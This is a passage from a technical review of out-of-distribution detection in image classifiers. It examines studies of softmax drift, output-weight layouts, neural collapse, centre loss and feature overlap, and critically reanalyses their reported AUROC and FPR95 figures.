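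Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including photographs, skin lesions, faces and product reviews, with three loss functions. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a small classifier to tell it from the training data. They measured how far each prediction was from the constant, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence for classifiers. With ten equally common classes, the divergence is 0 for a prediction that gives every class the same probability and about 2.3 for a completely certain one. As test sets became easier to tell from the training data, the average divergence fell.

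In an earlier example, an unseen class's logits averaged to a three-way tie although every prediction was almost certain. Kang and colleagues' measure would not show a tie there, because it compares each image's prediction with the constant before averaging. The result is still an average, so it could hide a minority of confident errors.

They explain the drift by the size of the activations. Activations from training images tend to occupy the same few directions as a layer's weights. Activations from unfamiliar inputs align less with these directions, so multiplying them by the weights gives smaller values. This shrinkage accumulates across layers until little of the input's signal is left, and the constants added at each layer determine the output. In their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, those constants alone gave an output close to the optimal constant solution.

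Kang and colleagues also prove a simplified version for two classes. Training a sufficiently deep and wide ReLU network with very small steps makes each layer's weight matrix respond to almost only one direction. If activations from unfamiliar inputs fall outside that direction at any layer, the final output is small. Kang and colleagues don't prove that the activations will fall outside it, but they hypothesise that they will, arguing that nothing in training aligns unfamiliar inputs with the weights.

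Predictions do not always drift towards the constant. MNIST digits altered to mislead the network produced larger activations, and the predictions moved away from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions drifted towards the constant on blurred faces but away from it on faces with speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the speckled faces, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. An unfamiliar input that contains a feature the network has learned to detect can therefore produce a prediction that does not drift towards the constant. A letter made of digit-like strokes might do the same.

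The experiments also concern known classes with a changed appearance, such as rotated digits and noisy cars, so they don't directly show what happens with new classes like letters. The drift also doesn't make a classifier abstain by itself. In one test, a wrong label cost four points, a correct one earned one point and abstaining scored zero. A standard classifier almost never abstained, however unfamiliar the images became, while a network trained to predict the score of each option abstained more often as the images became less familiar. With ten equally common classes, that network drifts towards constant predictions of −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for abstaining, which makes it cautious.

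The results of Hein and colleagues and Kang and colleagues are compatible because they concern different inputs. Scaling an image makes its features longer until the constants no longer matter, whereas the changes that Kang and colleagues tested usually made the features shorter until little but the constants mattered. Pearce and colleagues give an approximate formula that covers both. If the K output weights have length 1 and are evenly spread, and the features make equal angles with all the classes other than the predicted one, then

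softmax confidence ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp(−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + cos θ)))

where θ is the angle between the features and the weights of the predicted class. In a network trained on three digits, one item of clothing had features of length 1.5 and a cosine of 0.25. The formula gives a confidence of 61%, reasonably close to the actual 56%. A digit with a length of 9.8 and a cosine of 0.64 gets practically 100% from both.

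### What happens when the output weights are badly placed?

The formula assumes evenly spread output weights, as in neural collapse. To test whether this layout matters, Pearce and colleagues froze the output weights of a small convolutional network in one of four layouts, then trained the other layers on three MNIST classes. The network had 16 features in its last hidden layer. They used Fashion-MNIST for the unfamiliar images. For comparison, they also trained a network with nothing frozen.

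| Output weights | Accuracy | Cross-entropy loss | AUROC on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 99.5% | 0.011 | 98.6% |
| Frozen, evenly spread | 99.6% | 0.014 | 98.9% |
| Frozen, "lopsided" | 99.2% | 0.079 | 73.6% |
| Frozen, "sandwich" | 99.5% | 0.360 | 71.6% |
| Frozen, "stack" | 99.3% | 0.276 | 69.5% |

All five networks classified the digits with almost equal accuracy, but their AUROCs ranged from 69.5% to 98.9%. Accuracy is therefore a very weak indicator of whether a network's softmax confidence can detect unfamiliar images.

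Pearce and colleagues use a two-feature example to show how a poor layout of class weights can cause errors. In their sandwich layout, the weights of two classes point in opposite directions, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the third class's weights, (0, 1), lie between them. An input with features (1, 0) points in exactly the same direction as the first class's weights and gets 66.5% confidence. Turning the features about 26° away, to (0.9, −0.44), worsens that match but raises the confidence to 70%, because the features also turn away from the third class. If the three weight vectors were spread evenly around a circle, the same turn would lower the confidence from 69% to 64%.

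The losses suggest another explanation for the low AUROCs. A loss of 0.36 corresponds to a typical probability of about 70% for the correct digit, compared with about 99% in the normally trained network. Networks with the sandwich and stack layouts probably assigned low confidence to familiar digits too, which would make clothing harder to pick out even if they were no more confident about it. The experiment also doesn't separate errors in the output layer from those in the representation, because freezing the output weights changes the features that the other layers learn, and Pearce and colleagues report no density score for these networks.

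The even layout did not clearly improve on normal training either. The 0.3-point difference is smaller than the uncertainty over three runs, because normal training had already produced a similar layout. In larger networks, Pearce and colleagues also found a nearly even layout of output weights, although the weights for related classes, such as dog breeds, pointed in slightly similar directions.

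A well-arranged latent space isn't sufficient by itself. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on two-dimensional points, and it remained confident far from the data even though its decision boundaries were evenly spaced. With two coordinates, the hidden layers have little to filter out, and the obvious way to create an outlier is to scale a familiar point. Images give the layers more to filter out. When they fed about 100 million random black-and-white images of 9 by 9 pixels to a digit network, the images it classified most confidently contained recognisable traces of digits. In another test, adding convolutional layers kept improving the detection of unfamiliar images even after accuracy had levelled off.

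### How much of the error is overlap?

To estimate how much each cause contributes, Pearce and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on each of five datasets and used the other four as unfamiliar data. They compared scores computed from the same features:

1. Start with the entropy of the softmax probabilities, a relative of softmax confidence that uses all the classes and is highest for a tie.
2. Divide the logits by ten and compute the entropy again. Any gain in AUROC removes the effect of saturation, where probabilities are so close to 100% that the computer rounds them to the same number and can't rank them.
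3. Fit a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and use low density as the warning. Count the further gain as errors due to extrapolation and ambiguity together.
4. Count whatever is still missing from 100% as feature overlap.

Saturation cost the five networks nothing, which leaves two columns of losses, in percentage points of AUROC:

| Training data | AUROC of entropy | AUROC of density | Extrapolation and ambiguity | Overlap |
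|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The published table lists the CIFAR-10 overlap as 0.7, which must be a misprint for 10.7, because the AUROC of 89.3% is 10.7 points short of 100% and only 10.7 produces the published mean of 7.4. According to the table's caption, saturation is the main cause of failure, but its value in the table is zero, and the paper's text attributes the failure to overlap.

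On average, overlap accounts for nearly two-thirds of the loss, so a perfect density score on the same features would leave most of the problem unsolved. This conclusion depends on how well the Gaussian mixture describes the features, because the method counts every failure of the mixture as overlap. Density had a lower AUROC than entropy for the CIFAR-100 network tested on CIFAR-10 (74.7% against 76.3%) and for the SVHN network tested on Fashion-MNIST (95.6% against 97.5%). In both cases the density score missed useful information in the features, so the method overestimated the overlap.

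Even an exact density would not establish whether an error comes from the output layer or the representation, because a different rule might catch inputs that density misses, as in the earlier example of letters packed tightly at the centre of the 3s. The overlap column is therefore better read as the share of errors that this density score could not fix.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. Pearce and colleagues tuned the mixture to maximise the AUROC, trying different numbers of Gaussians and covariance shapes, among other settings. A user without the unfamiliar images could not tune it this way and would probably see a smaller gain over softmax.

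The SVHN figure has a further problem. Its network was trained on house numbers, and one of its four unfamiliar datasets was MNIST, which contains the same ten digits. If the network correctly placed an MNIST 3 among its own 3s, the calculation would still count this as an error. MNIST contributed 14.1 points of overlap, against about 4.4 for each of the other three datasets. Leaving it out lowers the SVHN network's average overlap from 6.8 to 4.4 points, and the mean over all five networks from 7.4 to 6.9. Overlap remains the larger category, but some of it came from digits the network recognised correctly.

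### Why digits flatter distance-based scores

For the MNIST network, softmax entropy fell 3.7 points short of a perfect AUROC, and using density instead recovered 3.2 of those points (86%). For the CIFAR-100 network, entropy fell 19.4 points short and density recovered 2.0 (about a tenth). These results suggest that most of the MNIST network's confident errors come from the output layer and can be fixed with a distance-based score, while most of the CIFAR-100 network's come from the representation. Testing only on MNIST would therefore overstate how much a distance-based score helps.

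A density estimate may not be necessary for the MNIST digits. Pearce and colleagues also tested the cosine between an input's features and the closest output weights, which ignores the features' length. For the MNIST network, the cosine had an average AUROC of 98.9%, recovering 2.6 of the 3.2 points without a covariance or any stored training features. For the CIFAR-100 network, it was only 0.2 points better than entropy.

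The choice of unfamiliar images makes MNIST look even easier. Pearce and colleagues tested it on clothing, house numbers and two sets of photographs, all of which look less like handwritten digits than handwritten letters do. In the separate experiment by Hein and colleagues, softmax confidence had an AUROC of 97% on clothing and 88% on letters. Extrapolation could explain some of the additional errors on letters, but overlap is also a plausible cause because letters and digits share strokes. The overlap of 0.5 points on the easier images therefore doesn't show how many letters lie among the digits.

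The large figure for Fashion-MNIST, 9.7 points, is harder to interpret because the method does not separate extrapolation from ambiguity. Shirts, coats and pullovers look alike in small greyscale images, and the network misclassified 5.5% of the test images. Much of the figure could therefore come from low confidence on familiar clothing.

### The near-perfect scores of pretrained networks

Pearce and colleagues repeated the calculation with an EfficientNet-B1 already trained to classify ImageNet photographs. They trained it further on each of five small datasets, again using the other four as unfamiliar data. The datasets contained satellite images, microscope images of colorectal tissue, pets, flowers and bean leaves. Density reached an average AUROC of 100.0% after rounding, and the estimated overlap was 0.0 points.

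Pearce and colleagues conclude that pretraining largely eliminates feature overlap. This is hard to judge from these datasets, because a cat looks nothing like a tissue sample or a field seen from above, and colour and texture alone might be enough to tell them apart. Softmax entropy already had an average AUROC of 99.5%, which left almost no room for a better score to improve on it. They also report no network trained from scratch on these five datasets, so the improvement over the ResNet-18 could come from the pretraining, the different network or the easier images. A harder test would use unfamiliar images that resemble the known classes, such as flower species missing from the training set. Later studies of pretrained networks include tests of this kind.

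## Does packing each class more tightly improve detection?

If an unfamiliar input has the same features as a familiar one, a new score cannot detect it, so the network has to be trained differently. Several researchers have tried training networks to form tighter clusters, but their results disagree, partly because most of the experiments also changed other things.

### Losses that shape the clusters

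Centre loss is the most direct way to tighten a cluster. It keeps a centre c for each class, updates the centres as training proceeds, and penalises each image's squared distance from the centre of its own class y:

loss = cross-entropy + λ × average of ½‖z − c_y‖²

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. An image 2 units from its centre adds 2λ and an image 1 unit away adds 0.5λ, so the penalty acts mostly on the images furthest out. Centre loss does not push different classes apart. It would be zero if every image of every class had the same features, and only the cross-entropy term prevents this.

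CIDER, a method from Ming, Sun and colleagues (2022) in *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, also controls the distance between classes. It divides each feature vector by its length, giving u, and keeps a prototype m of length 1 for each class, which is a running average of the class's features. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

compactness = average over images of −log [exp(u · m_y / τ) / sum over classes of exp(u · m_c / τ)]

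dispersion = average over classes of log [average over the other classes of exp(m_c · m_j / τ)]

The compactness loss is cross-entropy with the prototypes in place of the output weights, so it falls as an image's embedding points more towards its own class's prototype and away from the others. The dispersion loss mostly penalises the closest pairs of classes. With τ = 0.1, two prototypes 60° apart contribute exp(5), or about 148, while two at the 96.4° of a perfect ten-class frame contribute about 0.33. The dispersion loss is lowest when the prototypes form that frame, so CIDER trains towards the geometry of neural collapse from the start.

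Dinari and Freifeld (2022), in *Variational- and Metric-based Deep Latent Space for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that real clusters are often far from Gaussian, and that many unfamiliar inputs fall inside the Gaussians a detector fits to them. They therefore train an additional model on a network's features to produce a new latent space where each class is a nearly round Gaussian, far from the other classes and from the origin. This leaves the region around the origin free for unfamiliar inputs. One of their losses is a triplet loss, which requires an image to be closer, by some margin, to another image of its class than to an image of a different class.

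Both papers report better detection than earlier methods, but neither isolates the effect of tighter classes. CIDER also pushes the classes apart, and Dinari and Freifeld's detector also uses how well the model can reconstruct an input's features.

Tighter clusters improve detection only if the network's hidden layers don't also map unfamiliar inputs into them. Overlap occurs because the same layers process both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Methods that tighten clusters are based on the intuition that smaller clusters leave more empty space, but the space is already almost entirely empty. Halving a cluster's radius in 256 dimensions divides its volume by 2²⁵⁶, yet even the original cluster fills a negligible part of the space, so unfamiliar features placed at random would almost never land in a cluster of either size.

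### Normalised features and early collapse

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2023), in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, made a much simpler change. They divided each feature vector by its length before passing it to the output layer (L2 normalisation), so the layer can use only the vector's direction. Because all the feature vectors then have equal length, one part of neural collapse is in place from the first step. *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features* (2022) cites many earlier results in which such normalisation improved class separation.

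In the first version of *Inducing Early Neural Collapse in Deep Neural Networks for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022), Haas and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, repeating each experiment from 15 random starting points, and used street-view house numbers (SVHN) as the unfamiliar images. They scored images with Mukhoti and colleagues' density method, which uses a separate Gaussian for each class. A normalised ResNet-18 reached a higher average AUROC after 60 epochs than an ordinary one after 350, and its worst run was 4.7 percentage points better, but its accuracy was 0.8 points lower. They also compared a larger network, ResNet-50, after 100 epochs with normalisation and 350 without. The normalised network's worst run was 2.4 points better, but its average AUROC was a point lower.

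After 60 epochs, most measures of neural collapse were about ten times lower with normalisation than without it. Normalisation brought both earlier collapse and better detection, but this doesn't establish that the collapse caused the improvement. In the networks without normalisation, Haas and colleagues found that AUROC rose over the whole training run as the angles between class means became more equal, with a correlation of −0.89 between AUROC and the inequality of the angles. But almost anything that improves during training would correlate with AUROC. Between epochs 150 and 350, after most of the learning had taken place, the correlation disappeared.

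Haas and colleagues' other experiment is more informative because they intervened on the collapse itself. They took the 15 ordinary ResNet-18 networks at epoch 50 and continued training two copies of each. The control copy kept the cross-entropy loss. For the other copy, they replaced it with the sum of six measures of collapse: NC1, how unequal the class means are in length and in angle, the same two measures for the output weights, and how poorly the means and the weights line up. After two epochs, the AUROC had risen by an average of 3.8 points in the copies trained to increase collapse and 0.8 points in the controls. The controls' average gain never exceeded 1.7 points over 20 epochs.

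After about seven epochs of training on the collapse measures, however, nearly all the networks had fallen below their best AUROC. Haas and colleagues conclude that more collapse is not always better, and they found no amount of collapse, on any single measure or in total, that correlated directly with AUROC. The early gain is evidence for collapse, but we can't attribute it to tighter clusters alone, because five other measures changed along with NC1. The two groups also differed in batch size (the number of images in each training step), with 2,048 for the collapse group and 1,024 for the other networks.

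### What normalisation does to feature length

In a later paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization*, Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2024) give a different explanation of why normalisation helps. They still normalise the features for the output layer, but use the length of the feature vector before normalisation as the score.

They argue that ordinary training spoils this score. Cross-entropy is lowest when all feature vectors have the same length, so a network learns to produce similar lengths for all images. With normalisation, the output layer never receives the length, so the loss no longer pushes the lengths together. Instead, the lengths tend to grow, because changing a feature vector's length does not change the loss and the gradient is therefore always perpendicular to the vector. A step of 1 unit at right angles to a vector of length 10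 produces a vector of length √101, and a hundred such steps produce one of length √200, or about 14.1. This is only an approximation, because training changes the weights and not the features directly.

Features that move a lot during training should therefore end up long. Haas and colleagues confirmed this for CIFAR-10 by grouping the training images by final feature length and adding up how far each group's features had moved between epochs. They suggest that common visual patterns receive the most consistent weight updates, so feature length reflects how familiar an image's patterns are. They leave a causal test of this last step to future work.

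The table gives the AUROC of feature length for ResNet-18 networks. On CIFAR-10, the network without normalisation trained for 350 epochs and the one with normalisation for 60. Both Tiny ImageNet networks trained for 60 epochs.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Without normalisation | With normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 77.8% | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 81.0% | 88.7% |
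| Tiny ImageNet | SVHN | 65.7% | 85.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 63.5% | 62.0% |

Normalisation improved detection considerably for three of the four pairs. It made detection slightly worse for the fourth, and it also reduced the Tiny ImageNet network's accuracy from 46.5% to 39.9%. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of normalisation, because feature length is a poor score for an ordinary network and a user would probably choose a different score.

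Training the normalised networks for longer usually did not help. For the ResNet-50, going from 100 to 350 epochs lowered the AUROC on SVHN from 98.6% to 96.1% and on CIFAR-100 from 90.4% to 88.9%. For the ResNet-18, going from 60 to 350 epochs lowered it on SVHN from 97.4% to 96.0% but raised it on CIFAR-100 from 88.7% to 89.7%. If tighter clusters made the method work, longer training should have improved it further. Haas and colleagues state that the method does not need neural collapse, and they call the connection suggested in their earlier paper unclear.

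The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because the earlier paper's density score uses only the directions of the features and the later paper's score uses only their lengths. Normalisation can pull the directions of a class's features together while letting their lengths spread apart, so a single network can have strongly collapsed features after normalisation and widely varying ones before it.

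Other researchers cite this work for opposite conclusions. Ben Ammar and colleagues cite the 2023 paper as showing that collapsed networks detect unfamiliar inputs better. *Beyond the Class Subspace* cites Haas and colleagues for the observation that nearly collapsed representations make detection harder and that normalisation partly fixes this. The second reading is consistent with the argument about lengths, but not with the experiment in which training on the collapse measures raised the AUROC.

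### A frozen projector

Harun and colleagues make the broadest claim in favour of tight clusters. They argue that stronger collapse improves the detection of new classes but makes a network's features less useful for learning those classes. They measured NC1 and FPR95 in many layers of a VGG17 network trained on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, using four unfamiliar datasets. Layers with lower NC1 tended to accept fewer unfamiliar images, and the correlation between NC1 and FPR95 was 0.77.

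They had first rescaled the errors so that, for every dataset, the best layer scored 0 and the worst scored 1. This makes the datasets comparable but hides how much the layers differ. A dataset where every layer does almost equally badly counts as much as one where the choice of layer matters a lot.

The more serious problem is that the layers with tighter clusters are also deeper in the network. Their features have been through more processing and are better suited to telling the classes apart. Either difference could improve detection, so comparing layers can't show whether the tighter clusters help.

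Harun and colleagues then built networks designed to have both kinds of features. The main part, the encoder, has an extra loss that keeps its features spread out:

spread loss = −average over images of log (distance to the nearest other image in the batch)

The loss has a term for each image that rises by 0.69 when the distance to the image's nearest neighbour halves, so it discourages tight packing. The encoder feeds into a projector, two layers whose weights form an evenly spaced frame and stay fixed during training. The projector's output has length 1 and goes to an ordinary trainable output layer. The encoder supplies features for learning new classes, and the full network detects them.

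| Network | NC1, ordinary | NC1, with projector | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, with projector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG17 | 0.766 | 0.393 | 94.92% | 65.10% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.110 | 0.341 | 97.40% | 69.70% |
| ViT-Tiny | 2.467 | 2.748 | 90.17% | 83.16% |

The FPR95 is an average over eight unfamiliar datasets. A detector that assigned scores at random would have an FPR95 of 95%, so at this threshold the ordinary VGG17 did no better than chance and the ordinary ResNet-18 did worse. The method clearly helped, lowering the VGG17's FPR95 by 30 points, but from a very poor starting point. The improvement also varied widely between datasets. The VGG17's FPR95 fell from 98% to 42% on photographs of flowers but stayed at about 99% on photographs of aircraft.

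Some of the remaining errors may be correct answers, because two of the eight unfamiliar datasets may include images of known classes. One consists of photographs of cats and dogs, and the 100 known classes include Chihuahuas, boxers, Rottweilers and many other breeds of dog. The other contains artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

The vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, improved at detection by 7 points even though its NC1 rose, which means its clusters became looser. Something other than tighter clusters must have helped at least this network.

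### Ten versions of one network

Harun and colleagues also changed one part of the VGG17 design at a time, which allows a better test than comparing layers. All the values below come from the projector, at the end of the network. The rows run from the tightest clusters to the loosest.

| Version of the VGG17 | NC1 | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen output layer as well | 0.088 | 69.49% |
| No spread loss | 0.260 | 67.46% |
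| Wider projector | 0.320 | 69.73% |
| Batch normalisation in the encoder | 0.372 | 69.47% |
| One-layer projector | 0.375 | 87.37% |
| Final design | 0.393 | 65.10% |
| Stronger spread loss | 0.428 | 65.87% |
| Squared error in place of cross-entropy | 0.469 | 71.84% |
| Trainable projector | 0.498 | 74.00% |
| No normalisation of the projector's output | 0.579 | 68.93% |

The FPR95 does not rise steadily down the table, as it would if tighter clusters were the main cause of better detection. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.07, or 0.2 excluding the one-layer projector. Ten networks are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but these results do not support a strong one.

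Two of the changes had the effects Harun and colleagues predict. Freezing the projector lowered NC1 from 0.498 to 0.393 and the FPR95 by 9 points, and normalising its output lowered NC1 from 0.579 to 0.393 and the FPR95 by 4 points. But freezing the output layer produced by far the tightest clusters, with an NC1 of 0.088, and raised the FPR95 by 4 points. Harun and colleagues conclude that imposing collapse on the output layer is a poor choice. Removing the spread loss also tightened the projector's clusters and made detection slightly worse.

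The one-layer projector is the clearest counterexample. Its clusters were slightly tighter than the final design's, but it accepted 87% of unfamiliar images, compared with 65% for the final design. In the same network, the projector's clusters were also much tighter than the encoder's (NC1 of 0.375 versus 1.673), but its FPR95 was slightly higher than the encoder's 86.55%. The second frozen layer evidently improves detection in a way that NC1 does not measure.

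There is also a mismatch between the explanation and the score. Harun and colleagues used energy, which combines all the logits into one number:

energy score = log (exp(ℓ₁) + exp(ℓ₂) + … + exp(ℓ_K))

A low energy value signals that an input may be out-of-distribution. Unlike softmax confidence, energy falls when all the logits fall together, but it still depends on the features only through the logits. In the earlier example with two features, point A and a typical 3 have the same logits and therefore the same energy, even though A is far outside the cluster. Better detection with energy therefore doesn't show that a distance-based score would improve, and distance-based scores should benefit most directly from tight clusters.

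The paper also proves that the entropy of the features, a measure of how spread out they are, falls without limit as every class shrinks to a point. This justifies using a spread loss to prevent collapse. But the proof covers only familiar inputs, so it doesn't show where unfamiliar ones land or whether tighter classes make them easier to detect.

The evidence for the other half of Harun and colleagues' claim is stronger. To test how useful each layer was for learning new classes, they trained a small classifier on its features to recognise the classes in the unfamiliar datasets. In the final VGG17, the classifier's average error was 42% with the encoder's features and 66% with the projector's. In forming tight clusters, the projector had therefore lost much of the information that distinguishes one new class from another. This need not harm detection, which only requires new classes to differ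 from known ones.

### The case against centre loss

Ray reached the opposite conclusion in the CIFAR-10 experiment mentioned earlier, where adding centre loss lowered the AUROC. Ray trained a ResNet-18 with and without this loss. The network combined features from a middle layer, which respond to texture, with features from the last stage, which respond more to objects. Centre loss did make the clusters tighter, raising the ratio of the distance between classes to the spread within them from 2.5 to 7.5.

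A small additional network, the calibration head, combined the Mahalanobis distance, the cosine to the closest class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities into a final score between 0 and 1. Ray trained this head to give low scores to CIFAR-10 images and high scores to 5,000 SVHN images and 2,000 images of noise. The SVHN test used 21,032 other images from the same collection, so the detector's training had already included house numbers.

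| Version | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With centre loss | 91.63% | 89.55% | 99.80% | 93.66% |
| Without centre loss | 93.72% | 90.79% | 100.00% | 94.83% |
| With centre loss, no SVHN for the head | 92.22% | 89.14% | 99.97% | 93.77% |
| Standard deviation over five runs with centre loss | 1.34 | 0.39 | 2.13 | 0.85 |

The first three rows come from one run each, all with the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the images. Ray repeated only the version with centre loss. Over five seeds, its average AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. If the other version varies as much, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of 0.85 × √2, or 1.2 points. The observed difference in average AUROC is also 1.2 points, so chance could easily account for it.

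The CIFAR-100 results are better evidence than the average that Ray emphasises. The difference on CIFAR-100 was again 1.2 points, but the AUROC varied much less between runs, and the same calculation gives a standard deviation of only 0.55. The head was also not trained on CIFAR-100 images, and Ray kept only the 50 of the dataset's 100 classes that have no close counterpart in CIFAR-10. A gap of more than two standard deviations suggests that centre loss did some harm, but confirming this would require several runs without it.

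The house-number images used to train the head probably don't explain the result. Both main versions used them, and leaving them out of the version with centre loss slightly raised its AUROC, even on SVHN. Ray describes this as a decline, but compares the SVHN figure from one version with the CIFAR-100 figure from the other.

Ray offers two explanations, smaller margins between classes and a distorted covariance, but the experiments test neither. Smaller margins are a doubtful explanation, because the classes had moved three times as far apart relative to their width, and Mahalanobis distance is measured relative to that width. A distorted covariance is more plausible, because very tight clusters can make the covariance matrix hard to invert reliably. Ray adds 0.00001 to every variance to make the inversion possible. If the normalised features lay about 0.1 from their class means, the average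 variance of each of the 512 features would be 0.01/512, or about 0.00002, only twice the added constant. In directions with less variance than average, the constant would dominate, and the detector would miss small but unusual deviations. The problem would then be how the detector uses tight clusters, and a smaller constant might fix it.

### A different kind of collapse

Logit normalisation is a training method that divides the logits by their length before computing the loss. This stops the network from reducing its loss by making all its logits larger, which was meant to prevent overconfidence. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) finds that the method also causes "dimensional collapse", in which the features stop varying in many directions of the latent space.

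The number of directions in which features vary is a separate property from how tightly each class is packed. The features of ten classes could form loose, overlapping clouds that vary in only three directions, or compact clusters that still vary slightly in all 512. The two properties are related at the extreme, because complete neural collapse leaves a ten-class network with only nine directions. An unfamiliar image that differs from the known classes only in a lost direction would have the same features as a familiar one.

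The paper also reports that the features of unfamiliar images gather near the origin. It shows this without a t-SNE map by directly plotting the features of SVHN images from a CIFAR-10 classifier with only two features in its last hidden layer. This effect need not hurt detection, since a detector based on feature length would find such images easily, but one that first divides features by their length would discard this information.

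The proposed remedy adds a term to the loss that makes training account for distances between features. The CVPR 2026 version of the paper, *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization*, reports that this improves many existing detection scores. This result supports keeping more directions in use, but it is not evidence that looser classes are better.

### Where the findings really conflict

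Harun and colleagues disagree with Ray about the general rule, with one paper recommending stronger collapse to improve detection and the other warning against it. Their experiments do not directly contradict each other. One tightened the output of a frozen projector and measured detection with an energy score, while the other tightened trainable features and used a learned combination of scores that included Mahalanobis distance. They also used different familiar images, and neither reported repeated runs for both versions it compared.

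Much of this evidence would fit a pattern in which tighter classes improve detection up to a point and then harm it. In the first Haas paper, training on the collapse measures improved detection for a few epochs and then harmed it. Harun and colleagues got worse detection from the version with by far the tightest clusters, and Ray added centre loss to a network whose ordinary training already encourages collapse. But the studies share no common scale of tightness on which to find a turning point. Ray's ratio is not NC1, and even within Harun and colleagues' table, networks with almost the same NC1 differ by 22 points in FPR95.

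A cleaner test would be to train the same network with several strengths of centre loss, repeat each run from several starting points, and apply the same distance-based scores to all of them. The test would also need to track how the features of unfamiliar inputs move, which neither centre loss nor NC1 measures.

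## Why do unfamiliar inputs land inside the clusters of known classes?

Training a classifier only requires features that distinguish the known classes. If an unfamiliar input differs from a known class in some other way, the hidden layers can discard that difference without raising the training loss. The input's features may then land among those of the known class. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) call this feature collapse in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*.

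### A network that detects only holes

Suppose a network learns to tell 0s from 1s, and the images vary in just two attributes. One is whether the shape encloses a hole. The other is whether it stands on two legs, as a capital A does.

| Image | Hole | Legs | Network 1: holes only | Network 2: holes and legs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| Digit 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
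| Letter A | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

Both networks classify the digits perfectly and can reach the same training loss. Network 1 maps the A to the same feature as a 0, so no score computed from that feature can distinguish them. Network 2 maps the A to a part of the feature space that contains no digits.

Training does not clearly favour either network. No digit in the example has legs, so the input for legs is always zero, and so is the gradient of any weight that multiplies it. Such a weight keeps its random starting value unless weight decay shrinks it, which can happen very slowly. The network may therefore still respond to legs, but only because of that random starting value.

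Some attributes, such as slant, vary among the digits without helping to classify them. If the network responds to slant, each class's logits scatter, so training lowers the loss by removing that response. A letter that was unusual only in its extreme slant would then land in a digit's cluster.

A classifier needs very little information about each image. *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection* (Garrepalli, 2022) puts the amount at the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, rounded up, which is 4 bits per image for ten classes. Real networks keep more than that, by varying amounts.

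Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained a network on two clusters of points in a plane, then fed it a grid of unrelated points. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line, and a marked point that had been far from both clusters was mapped onto one of the classes. They also compared two image classifiers whose output layer was a Gaussian process, which bases its confidence on the distance to training features. Both used the same kind of hidden layers and classified about 94% of CIFAR-10 correctly. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images, one had an AUROC of 49.8% and the other 87.6%.

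Van Amersfoort and colleagues trace the problem to a term in the training objective that falls as the features of training images become more alike, so minimising it directly encourages features to merge. For two images with similarity k, the term is roughly the logarithm of 1 − k², so raising k from 0 to 0.9 lowers it from 0 to −1.7. Ordinary classifiers are trained with cross-entropy, which has no such term, so these results may overstate the problem for them.

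### Dogs among the cats

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers "answer the wrong questions". A distance-based score measures whether an input's features are unusual, and softmax confidence measures how strongly the network favours one known class over the others, but neither measures whether the input came from a different distribution. A classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs might confidently label an aeroplane as one of them if the aeroplane has a feature that separates the two animals.

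A ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) demonstrates feature overlap. It classified 95% of images from those classes correctly, but the Mahalanobis score distinguished dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a plot of the two main directions of the latent space, the dogs covered almost the same area as the cats. This is probably because any feature that marks an image as an animal is enough to separate cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and dogs have such features too.

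The dog experiment is close to a worst case because the cat was the only known animal, so training did little to teach the network what distinguishes one animal from another. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) predicts that new classes very similar to known ones will get high confidence, and calls this general pattern a "familiarity trap". The dog experiment also relies on a single score and a two-dimensional plot. A different score might have shown a difference between the dogs and the cats that the Mahalanobis score did not.

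### How much of the difference survives?

For larger networks, Li and colleagues tried to measure the overlap directly. They paired each of four ImageNet classifiers with each of three sets of unfamiliar photographs. For each pair, they trained a linear classifier, the "oracle", to separate familiar from unfamiliar features using labelled examples of both, which no real detector has. They treat the oracle's AUROC on held-out images as a stand-in for the best any feature-based detector could achieve, and call the shortfall from 100% irreducible. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not cleanly separate the two groups.

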